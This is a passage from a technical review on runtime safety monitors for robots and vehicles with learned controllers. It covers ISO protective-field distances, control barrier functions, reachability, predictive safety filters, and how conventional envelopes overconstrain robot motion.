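With one metre of clear floor, the robot's maximum speed is $-0.3 + \sqrt{0.09 + 1.6} = 1.0$ metre per second. At a blind corner where the scanner can see only one metre ahead, a longer field would not help, because the scanner cannot detect anyone behind the rack. The robot must slow to 1.0 metre per second before reaching the corner.

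A similar calculation gives the size of the warning field. Suppose the robot uses a short protective field at speeds up to 1.0 metre per second and the long one above that. To get close to a standing crate without a protective stop, it must slow to that speed by the time the crate is 1.775 metres away. It travels 0.45 metres before it begins to brake and 0.625 metres while slowing down, so the warning field must reach at least 2.85 metres ahead.

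### When the person is walking too

So far the person has been standing still. If a picker walks towards the robot, both of them use up the gap, and the paper on humanoids accordingly adds the two speeds together. The robot in the example needs 0.3 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to brake. In those 1.8 seconds a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.88 metres. To ensure that the robot has stopped before they meet, the field needs an extra term:

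$$D_{\text{walking}} = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + Z + K\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) .$$

With the same response time, deceleration and measurement allowance as before, the lengths are:

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Field for a standing person (m) | Field for a person walking towards the robot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 1.755 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 3.080 |
| 1.5 | 1.775 | 4.655 |
| 2.0 | 2.800 | 6.480 |

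The shorter field gives much less protection against a collision with a walking person than the cautious assumptions behind it suggest. If somebody walks straight at the robot and the scanner detects them 1.775 metres away, the two collide about 0.6 seconds later. By then the robot has been braking for less than 0.3 seconds and is still moving at about 1.2 metres per second.

Whether a designer must add the walking term depends on which rule supplies the distance. The braking rule in ISO 3691-4, as ANSI summarises it, covers only how far the truck travels. The designer must add the person's speed when the machine-specific standard refers to ISO 13855, or when there is no machine-specific distance and the designer falls back on ISO 13855. The person's speed also belongs in the calculation whenever the risk assessment finds that somebody could walk into the robot's path and reach the robot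 while it is still moving.

The walking term is an established part of the calculation for robot arms. In ISO/TS 15066, a specification for arms that work close to people, the protective distance is the sum of the person's movement, the robot's movement before it reacts, its stopping distance, the intrusion distance and two allowances for measurement error. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, moved the formulas into a binding annex.

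Designers still have to assume a speed for the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), also about robot arms, assumes 0.8 metres per second given the size of the workspace, which is half the walking speed in ISO 13855. The arm reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15, so the person covers about 18 centimetres in that time. A mobile robot takes far longer to stop, so a wrong assumption about walking speed makes the protected zone too large or too small by metres.

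Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *SafeGuardPF*, use a formally proved version of the condition for a wheeled robot among moving obstacles. It guarantees "passive safety", which means that a collision can happen only when the robot is at rest. Somebody may still walk into it, but it will not be moving when they do. The robot may drive freely as long as its distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle satisfies

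$$d > \sqrt{2}\,\bigl(d_{\text{brake}} + d_{\text{obstacle}} + d_{\text{cycle}}\bigr) .$$

The braking distance is $d_{\text{brake}} = v^2/(2b)$, where $b$ is the deceleration. While the robot brakes, an obstacle with top speed $V$ moves $d_{\text{obstacle}} = Vv/b$. The last term, $d_{\text{cycle}} = (1 + A/b)\,(\epsilon(v+V) + A\epsilon^2/2)$, covers one control cycle of length $\epsilon$, during which the robot may still accelerate at up to $A$. If the robot cannot accelerate, the sum of these three distances equals the formula for a walking person without $Z$, with the cycle length in place of the response time. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ makes the required distance 41 per cent longer.

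In one of the group's examples, a robot drives at 1 metre per second and can brake and accelerate at only 0.3 metres per second squared, while an obstacle moves at up to 0.75 metres per second. The condition then requires a distance of 6.4 metres, compared with 2.6 metres if the obstacle could not move. The controller needs no information about the obstacle except its top speed, so it must assume that the obstacle is always coming straight at the robot.

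Many practical limits lie between the two cases. Negri's warehouse robot may drive at up to 1.0 metre per second when a person is two metres away. With the braking values used here, it could drive at 1.6 metres per second if the person were certain to stand still, but at only 0.6 if they might walk towards it. At one metre, Negri's limit is 0.5 metres per second, and the calculated speeds are 1.0 and 0.16. The limit is therefore stricter than necessary if the person stands still and too loose if they walk straight at the robot.

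### What a car may assume about other drivers

Even for the walking term, ISO 13855 bases its approach speeds on practical experience and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Every usable distance depends on assuming some limit on how others behave. Developers of automated cars have had to set these limits explicitly, because a car in traffic could not move at all if it had to be safe against everything other cars can do.

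Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, introduced an approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that a car with other vehicles on all sides can do nothing to avoid a collision if they close in. The approach therefore assumes that other road users observe certain duties, such as not cutting in recklessly, and proves that the car avoids collisions as long as they do.

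The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front one. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ in that time, and then brakes at a comfortable rate $b_r$. By the time it begins to brake, its speed may have risen to $u = v_r + a_{\max}\rho$. The front car can brake at up to $b_f$, which is more than $b_r$. The distance between them must be greater than

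$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right) .$$

The two terms containing $u$ are the distances the rear car covers before and during braking if it accelerates as hard as it can until it responds. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking as hard as it can. In the proof, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so ruling out a collision at both moments rules it out throughout. This depends on the front car being able to brake harder than the rear car does.

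If we set $v_f$ and $a_{\max}$ to zero, we get the robot's formula for a standing person, without the measurement allowance. The rule for cars allows a shorter distance when the front car is moving. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, 4 for comfortable braking and 8 for emergency braking. With these values, if both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the rear car has to keep 34.1 metres away. It would need 59.1 metres if the front car could stop dead, for example because a comet hit it, as Hasuo suggests, but the rule deliberately excludes such cases.

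The 34.1-metre gap depends on an assumption about how hard the front car can brake. It may not be enough if that car hits a stationary lorry and stops much faster than any brakes could manage. Hasuo accepts that collisions will still happen, because other drivers may break the rules, and suggests using the rules to decide who is liable. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility among drivers, but a robot's protective field is meant to prevent injury to a picker, whoever is at fault.

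Still, a robot whose field covers only its own stopping distance relies on a similar duty of people not to walk into it when they see it coming. Relying on this duty is easier to defend in a warehouse, where the employer can train everyone who works near the robots, than in the public zones that ISO 3691-4 excludes. It is least convincing when a picker steps out from behind a rack and neither the picker nor the robot has seen the other.

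## How does an envelope change what the learned component commands?

A protective field stops the robot whenever anything is inside it. Most mechanisms that control engineers have developed for learned controllers are less drastic. Some change the network's command only slightly, and others let the network keep control as long as the robot can still get to safety. The mechanisms differ in how early they intervene and in what engineers have to know about the robot beforehand.

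A robot driving towards a wall is enough to compare most of them. Suppose it comes round a corner at $v = 1$ m/s with a wall $d = 1.0$ m ahead. It can brake at up to $a = 1$ m/s² and has to keep 0.2 metres away from the wall, and the network proposes to hold the speed. Stopping takes $v^2/(2a) = 0.5$ metres, so the distance left before the last possible moment to brake is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} - 0.2 = 0.3 \text{ m}.$$

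The example ignores the response time, which at 0.3 seconds would use up exactly these 0.3 metres.

### Staying inside the envelope for good

The rule "stay at least 0.2 metres from the wall" does not work as an envelope. A robot 0.3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second obeys the rule but, like Hobbs and colleagues' car, can no longer stop in time.

An envelope should be a forward-invariant set of states, meaning that a robot that starts inside the set never leaves it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller, and no one can guarantee how the network will behave. Engineers therefore look for a set in which every state has at least one available command that keeps the robot inside. The monitor makes this set forward invariant by substituting such a command whenever the network's command would take the robot out of the set.

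Nobody has to simulate every possible future to check this. A theorem by Nagumo, which Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, present in a version for controlled systems, reduces the problem to the boundary of the set. At each point there, some command must move the state along the boundary or back inside. In the wall example, the boundary is $h = 0$. If $u$ is the robot's acceleration, negative when it brakes, $h$ changes at the rate

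$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v\,u}{a}.$$

Full braking, $u = -a$, makes this zero. The robot then moves along the boundary until it stops 0.2 metres from the wall, so the set $h \ge 0$ passes the test.

### Switching to a fallback

In the example, a switching monitor, as in the Simplex architecture, would do nothing until the robot was 0.7 metres from the wall, where $h = 0$, and would then brake as hard as the robot can.

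Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, use a switch of this kind on a four-legged robot that keeps learning as it walks through a real forest, and on an off-road vehicle in a simulated forest. Their safety set is defined by upper and lower limits on combinations of state variables such as speed. The robot follows the learning controller, which acts 20 times a second, while its state is inside the set. When the state leaves the set, a conventional controller that acts 200 times a second takes over until the state returns.

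As written, this rule acts only after the state has left the set. It can be safe only if engineers place the limits well inside the region from which the conventional controller can recover, so the learner cannot use the recoverable states outside those limits.

Testing the next state instead of the current one makes that strip thinner. *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes* (Kalisiak and van de Panne, 2004) describes a monitor that predicts the state a command will lead to one time step later. If that state is outside the envelope, the monitor substitutes the nearest safe command. One of the paper's examples is a rocket that has to land softly with limited thrust, which is a vertical version of the wall problem.

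Used alone, this test produced severe corrections because it left everything to the last step. The remedy was to extend the prediction over several steps and correct earlier and more mildly. One variant blends the two commands, giving the safe one more weight as the predicted exit comes closer. This was designed with a human driver in mind, who would otherwise suddenly lose control of the car. On a warehouse robot, the more likely problem is that abrupt braking upsets the load.

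Switching control back to the network also has to work. If the brakes are slightly better than assumed, $h$ rises above zero soon after the fallback takes over, and the network regains control and drives at the wall again. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the robot's motion erratic. Gao and colleagues' requirements for safe switching therefore include rules for returning control, like the one for Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, and enough lead time for sensing and switching delays.

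A switch needs a model of how the robot responds when the fallback takes over, but not a model of the network. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues show how much can be proved with such a model in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*. Their network steers a US Army off-road vehicle towards a series of waypoints. They count a state as safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint accurately, so the harm they consider is going off course rather than colliding.

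A computer-checked proof showed that a safe action taken in a safe state leaves the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state offers at least one safe action until the vehicle reaches the waypoint. A software tool then turned the proof into a monitor that only has to evaluate a few inequalities.

The researchers' first definition of safety proved too conservative in practice, so they relaxed it and redid the proofs. The model was a harder problem because it treats the vehicle as a point that can change its steering instantly on flat ground. The monitor worked well with a simulated vehicle nearly as simple as the model, but the real vehicle behaves differently enough that the researchers would need a more accurate model and a new proof.

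### Correcting the command with a barrier function

A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary, so the correction can start small and grow. The function is a number such as $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The usual condition is

$$\dot h \ge -g\,h,$$

where the gain $g$ is a constant that engineers choose. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to it, $h$ may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

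At every control cycle, the monitor looks for the command closest to the network's proposal that meets this condition:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -g\,h(x),$$

with $u$ restricted to what the motors and brakes can do. A monitor that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one in this way, instead of handing over to another controller, is a safety filter. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. The calculation is a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under linear limits, and a robot can solve it in real time.

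In the wall example, inserting $\dot h$ into the condition and solving for the acceleration gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{g\,h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $g = 2$ per second, the right-hand side is $2 \times 0.3 - 1 = -0.4$. The network commands a constant speed, but the filter makes the robot brake at 0.4 m/s². With $g = 5$, the limit is $+0.5$, so the filter would allow the constant speed or slight acceleration. A switching monitor would not act yet either.

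When the robot approaches at a steady speed, the gain $g$ determines how early the filter has to start braking. It first has to brake when $h = v/g$, which is $1/g$ seconds before the last possible moment. That is half a second for $g = 2$ and a fifth of a second for $g = 5$. The table shows what happens if the robot approaches the wall from further away and the network commands 1 metre per second throughout.

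| Monitor | Distance from the wall when braking begins (m) | Hardest braking on the way (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, $g = 2$ | 1.2 | about 0.74 |
| Barrier filter, $g = 5$ | 0.9 | about 0.97 |
| Switch at $h = 0$ | 0.7 | 1.00 |

All three monitors enforce the same safe set, and if the model is right, none of them lets the robot come closer than 0.2 metres. The gain affects only how early they override the network. A low gain gives smooth motion but also interferes when the network was about to turn away by itself.

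It also protects against errors in the model. If the brakes delivered only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the robot with the switch would stop 7.5 centimetres from the wall. The filter with $g = 2$ would still keep the required distance, because it never commands more than 0.74 m/s².

Two filters with the same safe set and the same gain can still disagree. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, use a barrier function for small drones that measures the margin as a speed. For the wall it would be

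$$h_{\text{speed}} = \sqrt{2a\,(d - 0.2)} - v = 0.26 \text{ m/s},$$

the difference between the highest speed from which the robot could still stop and its actual speed. It reaches zero in exactly the same states as $h$. With $g = 2$, however, it requires braking at only 0.26 m/s² instead of 0.4. (Chiu and colleagues use the filter only during training, partly because a filter has to run at a high rate to keep its guarantee and their drones have a single-core processor.)

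*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a barrier function from precomputed invariant sets so that engineers can change the strength of the correction while the robot is running. Choosing the nearest command keeps the correction small now but may lead to a large one a second later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) therefore proposes a filter that estimates the total correction still to come. This filter may adjust a command that is acceptable at the moment, but the barrier condition remains a hard limit.

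#### What the filter has to know

The quadratic program requires a command's effect on the robot's motion to be linear, so that twice the command has twice the effect. This holds for many robot models. The barrier function is harder to find. Distance to the wall alone does not work, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later, so no command could correct $\dot h$ immediately. Including the braking distance in $h$ solves this for the wall, but Wang and colleagues note that no construction works for every robot, and that the functions engineers find often describe a set smaller than the largest safe one.

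If the barrier function is wrong for the robot, the program may have no solution. In practice, filters often allow violations of the condition but penalise them heavily, so that the robot always receives a command. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that the safety guarantee holds only while the violation is zero.

Robots with many joints need a further simplification. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter to a humanoid whose walking controller is a neural network. The filter corrects the velocity command sent to the network, not the motion of individual joints. This requires only a model of a point moving across the floor and an estimate of how far the humanoid's actual steps deviate from the command. A second network, trained on recordings of the humanoid walking without obstacles, provides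 the estimate.

A computer checks the barrier condition at intervals, so the filter uses the form

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge \alpha\, h_{\text{now}},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes such a parameter as setting how quickly the filter begins to override the robot's controller near the boundary. At ten checks a second, a gain of 2 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.82$ and a gain of 5 to $\alpha = 0.61$. Yang and colleagues do not tune $\alpha$ by feel. They set a maximum probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps and calculate $\alpha$ from it, using a bound on how much the steps vary. The less predictable the walking, the more cautious the filter.

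With this filter, the humanoid walked outdoors among pedestrians. However, the guarantee depends on a learned estimate for one walking controller. Anyone who retrained that controller would have to record its errors again, and Wan and colleagues wanted monitors to avoid this dependence.

### Calculating the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the search for a good barrier function with a calculation. For every state, it computes the smallest margin the robot would have at any future time if it took the best possible evasive action from now on. This margin is the state's value $V$. If $V$ is negative, no command can keep the robot safe. All other states form the largest safe set, so a monitor that permitted any additional state would be unsafe under the same assumptions.

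The calculation divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards in time. Let $m(x)$ be the margin in state $x$ at this moment, and $x^{+}$ the state one time step later under command $u$. The value satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, m(x),\; \max_{u} V(x^{+}) \Bigr\}.$$

For the robot one metre from the wall, the procedure starts with the current margin, $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$ metres. Looking ahead one step of 0.1 seconds, the robot's best option is to brake fully, which leaves a margin of 0.705 metres. Looking ahead two steps gives 0.62 metres. After ten steps the robot has stopped, and the value stays at 0.3 metres. The formula for $h$ gave the same value, so the barrier function in the example already described the largest safe set. For a robot that can also steer among irregular obstacles, nobody can write down such a formula, but the grid calculation works the same way.

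The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The wall example has two variables, distance and speed, so it needs 10,000 grid points with 100 values per variable. Wang and colleagues' running example, a small car on a race track, has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. It would need 10 billion points at the same resolution, and a sixth variable would raise that to a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables, with calculation times from seconds to minutes.

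Waiting minutes for a safe set to be calculated is acceptable for a fixed race track. In a warehouse, the result is out of date as soon as somebody leaves a pallet in the aisle, because it is valid only for the obstacles included in the calculation. Engineers can save time by calculating a safe set once for the robot and a single obstacle, or by training a network to approximate the result, though the network's approximation does not have the original safety guarantee.

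The method needs the most complete model: how the robot moves, the limits of its motors and brakes, and where the obstacles are. If an obstacle can move, engineers can assume it always makes the worst possible move within a given speed limit. The set is therefore the largest only under these assumptions. A pessimistic estimate of braking performance shrinks it, just as it lengthens a protective field.

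Once the values are in memory, using them takes hardly any time. The simplest monitor lets the network drive while $V$ is positive and switches to the best evasive command at the last possible moment, when $V$ reaches zero. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the monitor has to wait that long because the evasive controller never lets $V$ fall. In the wall example, that controller would let the robot move closer to the wall only as far as it must while braking. Engineers can avoid the abrupt switch by using $V$ as a barrier function or by building a permitted rate of decrease into the calculation itself. The robot then gets both the largest safe set and the gradual correction of a barrier filter.

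### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

A predictive safety filter checks, several times a second, whether the robot could still reach a safe state after following the network's command. Instead of mapping out the safe set in advance, engineers only have to supply a small set of states in which the robot can remain indefinitely, such as standing still at a safe distance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from reachability and barrier functions, which need most of their calculation beforehand.

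In the wall example, the filter simulates 0.1 seconds of the network's command followed by full braking. Starting one metre away, the robot would stop 0.4 metres from the wall, so the filter accepts the command and stores the braking plan. It keeps accepting commands until the robot is 0.8 metres away. A tenth of a second later, following the next command would leave the robot unable to keep the required 0.2 metres from the wall, so the filter rejects it and the robot carries out the braking plan stored with the previous command.

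A failed search is harmless because the robot has already checked and stored a way out, so it never has to find a new one in an emergency. This guarantee assumes that the prediction was right. If a picker steps into the path of the stored plan, the plan may no longer be safe.

Many predictive filters search for the safe trajectory whose first command is closest to the learned component's proposal, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this method to racing, where the filter can correct any controller's inputs while the car drives near its physical limits. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) combines prediction with a barrier function. For complicated robots, engineers can usually find only a barrier function with a small safe set. Prediction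 enlarges this set by adding all the states from which a backup controller can reach the original set in time.

#### The choice of backup

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, found a weakness shared by several of these filters. The filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would work from the robot's current state, not whether the robot's normal course is safe. A robot that is in no danger can therefore fail the test because the backup its engineers gave it is unavailable.

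The demonstration uses a simulated hallway with a small recess in one wall. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot is safe only in the recess or in the goal area at the end. Its backup manoeuvre is to drive to the recess and wait, or to stay put if it has already reached the goal.

The first filter, a barrier filter built around the backup, keeps the robot in states from which it could retreat immediately. The second, model predictive shielding, checks whether the robot could follow its normal controller for another 0.1 seconds and then retreat. Both sent the robot back to the recess whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached the goal. The barrier filter left the normal command unchanged in 28.8 per cent of the time steps, and model predictive shielding did so in 55.3 per cent.

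The third filter, gatekeeper, tries many switching times up to ten seconds ahead and accepts the normal command if any of them works. The robot waited in the recess while the obstacle passed once, and gatekeeper then found that the robot could reach the goal before the obstacle came back. It left the command unchanged in 87.5 per cent of the steps. In a simulated motorway scenario, the other two filters made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear, whereas gatekeeper never intervened.

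These figures are averages over only five runs each, but the explanation for them has been proved: gatekeeper accepts the normal command in every state where model predictive shielding does. Looking ahead does not have to be slow either, since testing the switching times in parallel took 1.3 milliseconds per step in the hallway, the same as testing just one.

Predicting commands several seconds ahead is harder when a learned component issues them. Kim and colleagues used simple conventional controllers, and gatekeeper can calculate exactly what such a controller will command over the next ten seconds. To do the same for a network that steers by camera, gatekeeper would have to predict the camera images. The filter that interferes least therefore requires the most information about the network, whereas one that tests a single interval requires only the command the network has just issued.

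Planning also takes computing time, especially on robots with complicated motion. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a predictive filter on a real four-legged robot that had to place its feet between objects on the floor. Planning eight steps ahead instead of six made the corrections less aggressive, but each calculation took about 400 milliseconds instead of 200 on an external computer. A separate walking controller kept the robot upright during each calculation by adjusting its legs 50 times a second. Even so, 400 milliseconds might be too long if a person stepped in front of the robot.

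Some networks propose several plans, such as passing a crate on the left or on the right, and give each a probability. A filter that follows only the most likely plan may discard a safe alternative, and the most likely plan can change from one moment to the next. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead describes a filter that looks for the safe trajectory that best fits the whole distribution, so it can pass on the right when the left is blocked.

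### Commands that are safe by construction

The mechanisms described so far let the network propose any command and then correct it. Another approach is to redefine what the network's outputs mean so that every output stands for a safe command. ATACOM, a reinforcement learning method, represents the safety limits as a surface and translates each output into a movement along that surface. For example, if a robot hand has to stay on a table, ATACOM removes the part of the hand's velocity that points into or away from the table and keeps the part along the table.

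In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) placed ATACOM behind Octo, a general-purpose robot network, on a real robot arm that plays air hockey. They had trained Octo further on safe demonstrations. Without ATACOM, the arm still broke its limits badly, and more so as training went on, so safe examples were evidently not enough to teach the network safe behaviour. With ATACOM, the arm kept to its limits at every stage of training and also scored more often.

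ATACOM translates every command rather than intervening only at particular moments. It requires the robot's exact state, a model in which commands act linearly, and limits that engineers can write as smooth functions.

An air hockey table easily meets the last requirement because it is flat and never moves. For a mobile robot, the limits would have to come from the latest laser scan, and the distance to the nearest obstacle is not a smooth function of position. Halfway between two racks, the nearest rack changes from the left one to the right one, and the direction away from it reverses abruptly. Engineers would have to smooth the function at such points before the method could guide a robot down an aisle.

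## Why do conventional envelopes forbid more than safety requires?

Even a monitor that intervenes gently keeps the robot inside the permitted set, which is usually smaller than the physically safe one. In *Safe Adversarial Control Through Interaction*, Rank and Trapp (2026) complain that conventional envelopes "overconstrain" learned components and so remove much of the flexibility and performance gained from learning. They focus on robots that must get past people in narrow spaces, and they tested a remedy in a preliminary simulation. Their complaint covers several problems. Engineers can fix some by calculating more carefully, but others would remain even if every calculation were perfect.

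### Worst cases on top of worst cases

A protective field is long partly because its calculation uses the worst-case value for every quantity. Each choice is sensible on its own, but the combination almost never occurs. Suppose the response time, deceleration, measurement error and person's speed are each as bad as assumed in one encounter out of 100. If they vary independently, all four are that bad at once in one encounter out of 100 million.

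The four values are not quite independent. Dust makes a floor slippery and also disturbs the scanner, so weak braking and a poor measurement may well occur together. A safety case should therefore not cite the figure of one in 100 million. But unless the four worst values always occur together, a field long enough for all of them usually protects against much rarer events than engineers had in mind when they chose each value.

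The table shows how the permitted speed changes with the assumptions when the robot has one metre of clear floor. The robot from the earlier calculations (response time 0.3 seconds, deceleration 1.0 m/s², measurement allowance 0.2 metres) may drive at 1.0 metre per second if the person stands still. In the last column, the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second until the robot has stopped.

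| Assumption changed | Permitted speed, person standing (m/s) | Permitted speed, person walking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Deceleration 2.0 m/s² | 1.29 | 0.27 |
| Response time 0.15 s | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| Measurement allowance 0.1 m | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| All three | 1.62 | 0.60 |

Doubling the deceleration raises the permitted speed by 29 per cent. The assumption that the person keeps walking cuts it by 84 per cent, to a tenth of walking pace. Even with all three technical improvements, a robot facing a walking person must drive more slowly than the unimproved robot facing a standing person.

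Engineers can buy better brakes and faster scanners, but they have to judge how people will behave. Someone who sees a robot coming normally slows down or steps aside, so if engineers assume that people will do neither, the robot will crawl unnecessarily in most encounters. However, a picker who is reading a label while walking might not slow down or step aside.

### Comfort counted as safety

Some of the distance has nothing to do with safety. Trapp objects that monitors for cars mix comfort with safety. Trapp's car, which can stop in 9.6 metres, has to keep 24.1 only because its monitor assumes comfortable braking. Trapp does not state the speed or the decelerations, but both figures fit a car at 50 kilometres an hour (13.89 metres per second) that brakes at 4 m/s² in the first case and 10 m/s² in the second, with no reaction time:

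$$\frac{13.89^2}{2\times 4} = 24.1 \text{ m}, \qquad \frac{13.89^2}{2\times 10} = 9.6 \text{ m}.$$

This reconstruction is an inference, although Hasuo also quotes 4 m/s² for comfortable braking. A reaction time would lengthen both distances equally, so the comfortable version would still require 14.5 metres more. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the distances become 28.3 and 13.8 metres.

A limit of 9.6 metres is harder to defend as safe. A deceleration of 10 m/s² is slightly more than the acceleration due to gravity, and an ordinary car can reach it only with very good tyres on a dry road, if at all. At 8 m/s², Hasuo's value for emergency braking, the car would need 12.1 metres to stop. If the monitor triggered braking only when the obstacle was 9.6 metres away, the car would hit it at 22 kilometres an hour. The comfortable distance therefore contains a large reserve against poor grip,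 although nobody intended it to.

Trapp is right that the two concerns should be separate, and Trapp and colleagues' Safety-Counter-Player design is meant to separate them. Engineers would still have to choose a deceleration that the car can reliably achieve, which is probably well below 10 m/s².

A warehouse robot has no passenger to mind hard braking, but hard braking may topple a tall stack of crates, and a falling crate can hurt someone. If engineers assume a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² instead of 2.0 m/s² because of the load, the lower value is a safety limit while the robot is loaded. When the robot returns empty, the lower value only makes the field longer.

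### One limit for every situation

Conventional safety engineering tends to produce limits like this, which must hold in every situation. Trapp's article *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), written for the German research organisation Fraunhofer, explains why. Engineers consider a failure in each situation where it could happen, and the worst resulting risk determines how rigorously they must guard against it.

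One example in Trapp's slides is a cruise control that accelerates by itself. If this happens while the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing, the driver can hardly prevent harm, so the failure is rated C on the car industry's scale from A to D. On a motorway, the injuries could be worse, but the driver can control the car more easily, so the rating is only B. The resulting rule forbids unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for more than a second, and it has to meet level C everywhere, including on the motorway.

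Fixed limits also forbid more than safety requires, because they have to be safe in the worst conditions. The Fraunhofer article compares Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the distance rule for cars, with the light barriers that guard factory machines, because the rule's parameters do not adapt to the conditions. The deceleration in the rule should be different on a dry road, in heavy rain and on snow. For illustration, a car at 50 kilometres an hour that can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow needs 12.1 metres to stop on the dry road and 48.2 metres on snow. A single braking distance that is safe on snow is therefore four times as long as necessary on the dry road.

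In some situations a fixed rule makes the vehicle useless. The article describes a driverless shuttle that stops as soon as pedestrians get too close. This is sensible at speed, but in a crowd somebody is always too close, so once the shuttle has stopped it cannot start again. A human driver would edge forward and people would make way.

On MiR's warehouse robots, the protective field already changes with speed, load and direction, all of which the robot can establish without sensing its surroundings. Designers still assume the worst case mostly for conditions outside the robot, such as a wet floor or a person who may be about to turn round. At 1.5 metres per second and with a deceleration of 2.0 m/s², a field of 1.21 metres would be long enough for a standing person, but a monitor that has no sensor for the state of the floor must still use 1.775 metres.

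### Proofs that cover only part of the safe set

Even if engineers knew the floor, the load and the people exactly, they would usually still forbid more than safety requires. This is because, for most robots, they can calculate only an inner approximation of the safe set, a simpler shape that lies entirely inside it.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which the loss can be measured, because a formula gives the exact safe set. The system has two state variables. A drift pushes the state away from a target, and it pushes harder as the state gets further away. A controller of limited strength pushes back. Beyond a certain boundary the drift is stronger than the controller, and the state inevitably leaves the allowed region. The safe set is everything inside that boundary.

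The group's first envelope, an ellipse bent to suit the system, covered 40 per cent of the safe area. A filter built around a backup controller permitted 63 per cent. The best envelope reached 82.9 per cent after eight rounds of optimisation, and the backup filter would have had to predict almost twice as far ahead to match it. Most of the improvement over the first envelope did not need the more elaborate shape, because the largest ellipse that would have fitted, bent in the same way, covers 79 per cent.

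All these envelopes are provably safe, but each excludes some states from which the controller could have recovered. On a real robot with more variables, the excluded share is usually unknown because nobody can calculate the exact safe set for comparison. Judging by simple geometry, the share probably grows with the number of variables. If the safe set were a square and the envelope the largest circle inside it, the envelope would cover 79 per cent of the set. With a five-dimensional cube and ball, it would cover 16 per cent. Real safe sets are not cubes, but simple shapes generally cover their corners poorly, and in many dimensions most of the volume is in the corners.

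An inner approximation restricts a robot only if it excludes safe states that the task would use. It excludes none for the robot braking towards a wall, because the braking formula gives the whole safe set. Inner approximations therefore explain little of the length of an ordinary protective field. They matter more for robots that could stay safe by swerving or regaining their balance as well as by braking.

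### Models fail where performance is highest

Berrueta and colleagues object to the usual kind of proof for another reason. To show that a robot never leaves a set, engineers need a model of its motion that holds throughout the set, including at the edge, where tyres may be close to sliding or the surface may be poor. Models are least accurate in these conditions and engineers have the least data about them, yet many robots perform best there. A racing car, for example, is fastest when its tyres are near the limit of their grip. Engineers can leave out the region where they distrust the model or allow for a large model error, but either choice makes the envelope smaller.

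How much this matters depends on how close to its limits a robot has to work. A warehouse robot that brakes at 1.0 m/s² needs about a tenth of the grip that Trapp's car needs for its 9.6-metre stop. On dry concrete its wheels are far from sliding, and the simple braking formula is a good model. The objection becomes important when engineers try to shorten the field by braking much harder. It also becomes important when they remove the comfort margin from a car, because the monitor then relies on the model in the conditions where the model is hardest to get right.

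The choice of monitor also matters, because one that switches to a fallback mainly needs a good model of that fallback. The remedy Berrueta and colleagues call recoverability likewise certifies only the return to a trusted behaviour. This leaves less to model, but as they acknowledge, the guarantee is only as strong as the certificate for that behaviour, which must still work from wherever the robot is when the switch happens.

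### What the monitor cannot tell apart

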